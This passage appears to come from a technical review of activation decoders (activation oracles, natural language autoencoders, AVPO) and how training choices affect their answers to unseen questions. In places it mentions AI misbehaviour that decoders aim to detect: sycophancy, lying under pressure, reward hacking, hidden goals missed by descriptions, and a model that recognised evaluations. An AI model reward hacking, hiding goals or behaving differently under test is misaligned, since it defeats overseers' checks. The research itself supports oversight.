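| **Past tense** | We walked through London. | We walked through Paris. |
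| **Present tense** | We walk through London. | We walk through Paris. |

We then ask "Is this text in the past tense, and does it mention London?" The correct answer is "Yes" for 100 sentences and "No" for the other 300.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. A decoder that always answers "No" scores 75%. So does one that checks the tense perfectly and ignores London, because it goes wrong only on the 100 sentences like "We walked through Paris." Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, separates the two:

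| What the decoder does | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "No" | 75% | 50% |
| Checks only the tense | 75% | 83% |
| Treats "and" as "or" | 50% | 67% |
| Checks both, each with 90% accuracy | 90.5% | 87% |
| Checks both perfectly | 100% | 100% |

For the decoder that checks only the tense, TPR is 1 and TNR is 200/300, which average to 83%. A decoder that combines the conditions but makes some mistakes on each scores 87%, which is close, so we also need the rate of "Yes" answers for each kind of sentence. On "We walked through Paris", the tense-only decoder always answers "Yes", while the one that combines the conditions does so only 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). With 100 sentences of each kind, a gap that large would be easy to see.

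The same sentences can test whether a decoder handles negation. For "Is this text in the past tense, without mentioning London?", the correct answer is "Yes" only for sentences like "We walked through Paris." A decoder that ignores "without" but is otherwise perfect gets all of these sentences wrong, as well as all sentences like "We walked through London." Its balanced accuracy is 33%, worse than guessing. A decoder that checks only the tense gives the same answers as before.

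Comparison questions need a different set of texts. Suppose the decoder receives activations from two reviews and has to answer whether the first is more positive. If each pair has one glowing review and one terrible one, the decoder can succeed by reading only the first. This shortcut no longer works if the first review is always lukewarm and the second is better in half of the pairs and worse in the other half.

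Researchers can also combine activations before the decoder receives them, as Karvonen and colleagues did by subtracting one model's activations from another's. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* adds and subtracts the activations for words, as in the analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen, and checks whether the resulting description fits the combined meaning. This tests whether meanings can be added and subtracted in the activations, but the decoder never has to interpret an "and" or a "not" in a query.

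The test should cover perhaps ten pairs of properties. It should also ask about each property separately, using the same activations, and combine the two answers in code. If the decoder is right 90% of the time on each property and its errors are independent, the combined answers have a balanced accuracy of 87%. A lower score when one question asks about both properties would show how much accuracy the decoder loses by handling them together. An auditor could avoid that loss by asking two simple questions.

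## Which training choices help with unseen questions?

Decoders answered kinds of questions they were not trained on better when researchers trained them on more varied tasks, or on questions about the target model's own reasoning. The gains were mostly modest, and some of the changes also made the training data more like the tests.

### Stopping the decoder from copying

Pan and colleagues found early on that their decoder often failed to generalise when they built the training data in the obvious way. They told the target model to imagine it was a pirate, for example, then saved its activations and trained the decoder to describe the pirate. They report that three changes were important.

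Some examples hid the instruction's activations from the decoder so that it couldn't simply copy the instruction. Copying is otherwise possible because the activation for a word such as "pirate" still contains some of the word's initial vector.

The training activations also came from different parts of the conversation. Some came from the instruction alone, some from the user's message alone, and some from the message together with the reply. The decoder was therefore trained on both properties stated in the text and properties only implied by it.

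The last change ensured that the replies followed the instruction. When told "Imagine you are a pirate", a model sometimes replies normally, so the training answer "Like a pirate" is wrong about its activations. Stronger instructions helped, but having a more capable model write the whole conversation was more reliable.

The paper's main text doesn't report results for each change separately, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. The changes may have helped partly by making the training inputs more like the test inputs. The persona test supplied activations from the user's message only, and hiding the instruction during training gave the decoder the same kind of input.

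### Token positions and the mixture of tasks

Karvonen and colleagues varied the token position in training because a fixed one led to "brittle generalization", but they give no figures for this. Their decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained with a fixed position for single-activation classification, but its tests also used a fixed position, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

The researchers built up the mixture of training tasks in stages and tested each stage on twelve combinations of target model and test. The full mixture did best in ten of them and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. But each stage added both more kinds of tasks and more training data. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a more controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B.

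| Training set | SPQA and classification | Context prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 400,000 | 0 |
| Reduced mixture | 160,000 | 240,000 |
| Full mixture | 400,000 | 600,000 |

The reduced mixture beat the questions-only set on most tests, although it had 60% fewer questions of the kind used in the tests. The full mixture did best overall.

Adding context prediction to the training brought large gains for Qwen3-8B on PersonaQA and Taboo, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Predicting nearby text seems to give a decoder more general practice at using activations, rather than only making it better at reconstructing text.

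Both sets contain 400,000 examples, but the reduced mixture gave the decoder much more answer text to learn from. A classification answer is one word, while a context-prediction answer averages about 10 or 25 tokens, depending on which of the paper's two length ranges is right. A comparison with equal numbers of answer tokens would show how much of the gain comes from variety. The result may also be weaker for other models, since Karvonen and colleagues report that added tasks helped Qwen3-8B more than they helped the models in the secret-keeping tests.

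More training data doesn't always improve answers to new questions. Bauer and colleagues note that the loss on context prediction falls very predictably with more training, but warn that the decoder may only be learning surface patterns of text.

#### Questions about sparse-autoencoder features

More variety doesn't always help much either. Karvonen and colleagues also tried training on sparse-autoencoder features. They collected about 45,000 features with reliable descriptions and had four yes/no questions written about each. For a feature that responds to sports stadiums, the four questions might be whether it is related to sports, to stadiums, to libraries and to hospitals. In a second task, the decoder had to produce the five text passages that activated a feature most strongly.

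Training on this data brought modest gains on some of the held-out classification sets. It made little difference on the auditing tests, where some scores fell slightly. This may be because the new data gave the decoder about 180,000 more yes/no questions, and the classification tests also require a yes or no. The decoder also became much better at describing the features themselves. The researchers didn't take this work further, partly because generating the descriptions alone cost around $1,000.

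### Questions that the activations can answer

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* concludes that the weaknesses of the released AOs "look fixable". Bauer and colleagues tried to fix two of them, vague answers and invented details, and suspected that SPQA partly caused both. They thought that the answers to many SPQA questions are hard to retrieve from the activations, and that this encourages the decoder to guess.

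The training objective explains why this would happen. Training pushes the decoder's probability for an answer a towards P(a | V, q), the frequency of that answer given the activations V and the question q. If the activations contain nothing about the answer, then

P(a | V, q) = P(a | q)

and the decoder minimises its loss by giving each plausible answer as often as it occurs with that question. It learns to make a fluent guess, because no training answer says that the activations don't contain the information.

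The way AOs use SPQA could make this worse, because in half of the SPQA examples the decoder gets the activations of only one to three tokens. That may be enough to detect a pirate's tone, but probably not to recover a particular fact about the 1996 Olympics.

Bauer and colleagues propose two principles for better questions. "Solvability" means the activations should contain the answer. "Targetedness" means the decoder shouldn't be able to succeed by reconstructing the text. The principles are hard to satisfy together because the easiest way to guarantee that the activations contain an answer is to ask about something in the text.

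#### Splitting a chain of thought

To satisfy both principles, Bauer and colleagues used the target model's own reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. They asked for a question that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

For example, suppose a model calculates a train's travel time, writes "Let me double-check that", and then checks its conversion from minutes to hours. Sonnet could split the text after "Let me double-check that" and ask which step the model is about to check. The decoder gets activations from before the split and is trained to answer "the conversion from minutes to hours".

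Sonnet isn't given the activations, so it can only guess whether they contain the answer. Some answers may not be determined yet at the split, because the target model picks its words partly at random. If the target model would check the conversion in 60% of runs and the addition in the other 40%, no decoder can predict which one it will check more than 60% of the time.

It's also unclear how many of the questions can't be answered without activations. In an early trial, a text-only model trained on the same task did about as well as the AO. This suggests that many might be answerable from text alone, although Bauer and colleagues don't put much weight on that trial.

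### AObench and the size of the gains

Bauer and colleagues measured their changes on AObench, which contains eleven tests:

| What the tests cover | Individual tests |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the model's reasoning | Is the description specific? Is it free of obvious inventions? Does it get the subject right? Does it change when the same words come from a different context? |
| Predictions and numbers | Is the model about to revise its reasoning? Which multiple-choice answer would it give if interrupted? Which numbers are in an arithmetic problem? |
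| Unstated facts | Is information missing from the problem? Is the reply sycophantic? What is the secret word? Which persona is the model using? |

Every decoder trained on 50 million tokens, so the amount of data can't explain differences in the results. The scores are averages, adjusted so that guessing gets about zero.

| Change to the original AO recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
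| Context prediction on the target model's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.274 |
| New questions instead of SPQA | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

The new questions alone account for about a third of the total gain. The full recipe also reads five neighbouring layers and doubles the strength at which activations enter the decoder. In a separate comparison, moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the score by 0.025, and using layers 21 to 25 raised it by about 0.05. However, according to the project's conference abstract, using several layers did not substantially improve the test results, so the benefit of doing so is less certain.

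The paper describes the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in usability as substantial. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and a combined score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, although Bauer and colleagues note that more specific answers at first gave the decoder more chances to be wrong.

#### Better generalisation or closer training?

The new training questions are closer to AObench than the old ones were, because they are about a model's reasoning, as most AObench tests are. A decoder trained on them could therefore score higher on AObench without getting better at questions unlike those it was trained on.

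Some evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Bauer and colleagues report that scores improved on most of the individual tests and that no single test accounts for the result. AObench also includes secret words and personas, which the new questions don't cover directly. A stronger test would compare the two decoders on subjects that neither set of questions covers, such as what a model has inferred about its user. The new data is also disproportionately mathematical reasoning, so it would be useful to know whether the gains hold for conversations and creative writing.

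A model card on the site of FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, gives AObench results for another target model. A decoder trained with a newer recipe scored higher than one trained with the original recipe on specificity (0.858 vs. 0.614) and on changing its answer when the same words came from a different context (0.911 vs. 0.756), but slightly lower on avoiding obvious inventions (0.738 vs. 0.747). These figures are unreviewed, but they suggest that the usability gains extend to other models and that more specific answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

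### Extra training on particular tasks

A developer could also train a general decoder further on the questions that matter most. But when Bauer and colleagues trained decoders further on the hard questions from Ivanova and colleagues, the decoders only matched linear probes, which need less compute and are easier to check.

Narrow training can also hurt performance on other questions. When Bauer and colleagues trained a decoder on one task after another, it got worse at tasks that were not in the current batch. They recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks.

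The same paper also tested two methods that reward good answers instead of imitating reference answers. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the decoder often ended up repeating a narrow set of outputs. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that were specific and that changed when the activations came from a different context. It improved some test scores and lowered others. The main obstacle was that language models were unreliable judges of the answers.

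They also suggest training on activations from fine-tuned models to make decoders better at comparing models. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that such training can create blind spots for a hidden concept.

### Predicting behaviour

Choi, Huang and colleagues used a simpler mixture in their August 2026 report on scaling activation oracles. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), they trained their decoder for Qwen3.6-27B on two kinds of task, predicting the target model's behaviour and reconstructing its input text. Researchers can check a behaviour prediction by running the model, without needing to know what its activations contain.

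*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested this decoder on five sets of questions about misbehaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking (gaming the checks on a task instead of solving it). The table shows the mean AUC.

| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Asking the target model about its own reply | 0.776 |
| Choi and colleagues' decoder | 0.796 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |

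The decoder scored well above chance on questions that don't seem to be directly covered by either of its training tasks. But a stronger model did better with only the transcript, so some of the decoder's success could come from recovering the text. The comparison also doesn't include a decoder trained with an older recipe on the same target model, so it can't show whether behaviour prediction is a better training task than SPQA or classification.

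The paper's own method offers indirect evidence about training variety. It trains the target model to answer questions about itself in a separate "observer" role, with access to the whole conversation. An observer trained on an equal mix of predicting behaviour and explaining hidden traits reached a mean AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.878 for one trained only to predict behaviour and 0.890 for one trained only to explain hidden traits. The difference is small, and one of the test sets has only 40 items, but the difference is in the same direction as in the AO comparison.

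### Describing activations before anyone asks a question

All of these decoders learn from tasks with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this is a basic limitation. Researchers can write such tasks only when they can find out what the activations contain, so the training data is narrow and the decoder has to generalise to everything else.

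Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) is instead trained to describe an activation without a question. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared error

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description earns a high reward if it contains the information needed to rebuild the activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

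FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The method doesn't work without preliminary training, because the describing model at first produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

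A person or an ordinary chat model can then read the description and answer questions from it. This can reveal things no one thought to ask about. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. To find this with a question-trained decoder, they would have had to think to ask about the user's first language.

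#### Reconstructing the text first

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* introduces a similar two-stage method called AVPO. Its first model reconstructs the target model's input text from one activation, without being given a question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If the answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the reconstruction lacked the information or the second model misread it.

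The first model initially learns to reproduce the text word by word, which treats a person's name and the word "the" as equally important. The researchers then sample eight reconstructions of each text and use DPO to favour the better ones. They score a reconstruction x̂ of a text x by

R(x, x̂) = λ_g G + λ_d D + λ_a A

G measures whether x̂ supports the correct answer to a question about the gist of x, and D does the same for a question about a detail. A measures how well the names and numbers match. The λ weights sum to 1. The table gives results on a scale from 0 to 1 for activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

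| Method | Gist | Detail | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AO | 0.380 | 0.465 | 99.9% |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 | 100% |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.454 | 0.531 | 100% |
| AVPO before DPO | 0.415 | 0.500 | 97.1% |
| AVPO after four rounds of DPO | 0.593 | 0.624 | 92.9% |

Without DPO, describing first was no better than answering directly. The gain came from rewarding reconstructions that supported correct answers to gist and detail questions, and the test uses the same two kinds. So although the first model is never given a question, the training questions influenced what it learned to include. The results are good evidence that AVPO recovers more of a short text, but they don't show whether it helps with new kinds of question.

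Some of the improvement may also come from adapting to the scoring model, because Qwen3-32B answered and judged the questions during both training and testing. The share of highly repetitive reconstructions rose from 0.6% to 28.4% over the four rounds of DPO, which suggests that the scores don't fully reflect the quality of the text.

#### Does a description remove the problem?

A description makes new questions somewhat easier because the second model is an ordinary language model working with text. It can handle unfamiliar wording, a new form of answer, or a query that combines two conditions. A decoder that reads activations directly has to learn these skills when it is trained to decode, or carry them over from its original training.

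But a new property is still a problem if the description leaves it out. Let X be the fact that the question concerns. Since the second model sees only the description z, which the first model made from the activation V, information theory gives

I(X; z) ≤ I(X; V)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The second model can't recover what the first one dropped. It may still answer correctly from general knowledge, which brings back the uncertainty about where an answer came from.

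The information lost depends on what the first model learned to preserve. AVPO is designed to reproduce the input text, so questions about unstated internal state are largely outside its scope. In the Taboo test, for example, even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't reveal the secret, because the prompt doesn't include it.

An NLA can include unstated information because its reward depends on the whole activation. But the reward measures how much a fact changes the vector, not how important it is to an auditor. Suppose a hidden goal accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activations and is unrelated to anything else in the description. Mentioning it could raise the FVE by at most 0.001, so training provides little incentive to include it. With an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, the reconstruction misses 20% to 40% of the variance, which could easily include a small but important signal.

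There is evidence that NLAs pick up some unstated beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But no one can check what the model believed in these cases, and rewording a test changes its text as well as any belief about it, so either change could explain why the descriptions mentioned evaluation less. A test with a known answer would provide better evidence. For example, Qwen3.5-27B learned to print a section sign when it recognised an evaluation, so descriptions could be checked against that sign.

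Descriptions can also contain false details. An NLA might correctly identify that a text is about a royal dynasty but invent a particular king. A second model that sees only the description cannot spot the error, and may base a confident answer on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so giving the second model all of those descriptions should help.

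*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method between these two approaches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as passing the activation through a small set of learned concepts to produce the answer. This ties each answer to identifiable concepts, but a question about something that none of these concepts captures would have the same problem as a question about a fact missing from a description.

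The approaches can also be combined. Bauer and colleagues expect NLA training to prepare AOs for training on questions better than context prediction does. They suggest writing those questions about topics that recur in many NLA descriptions of the same activation, because the activation probably contains that information. The questions would then be more likely to be answerable from the activation, but they would cover only what the NLA already tends to mention.
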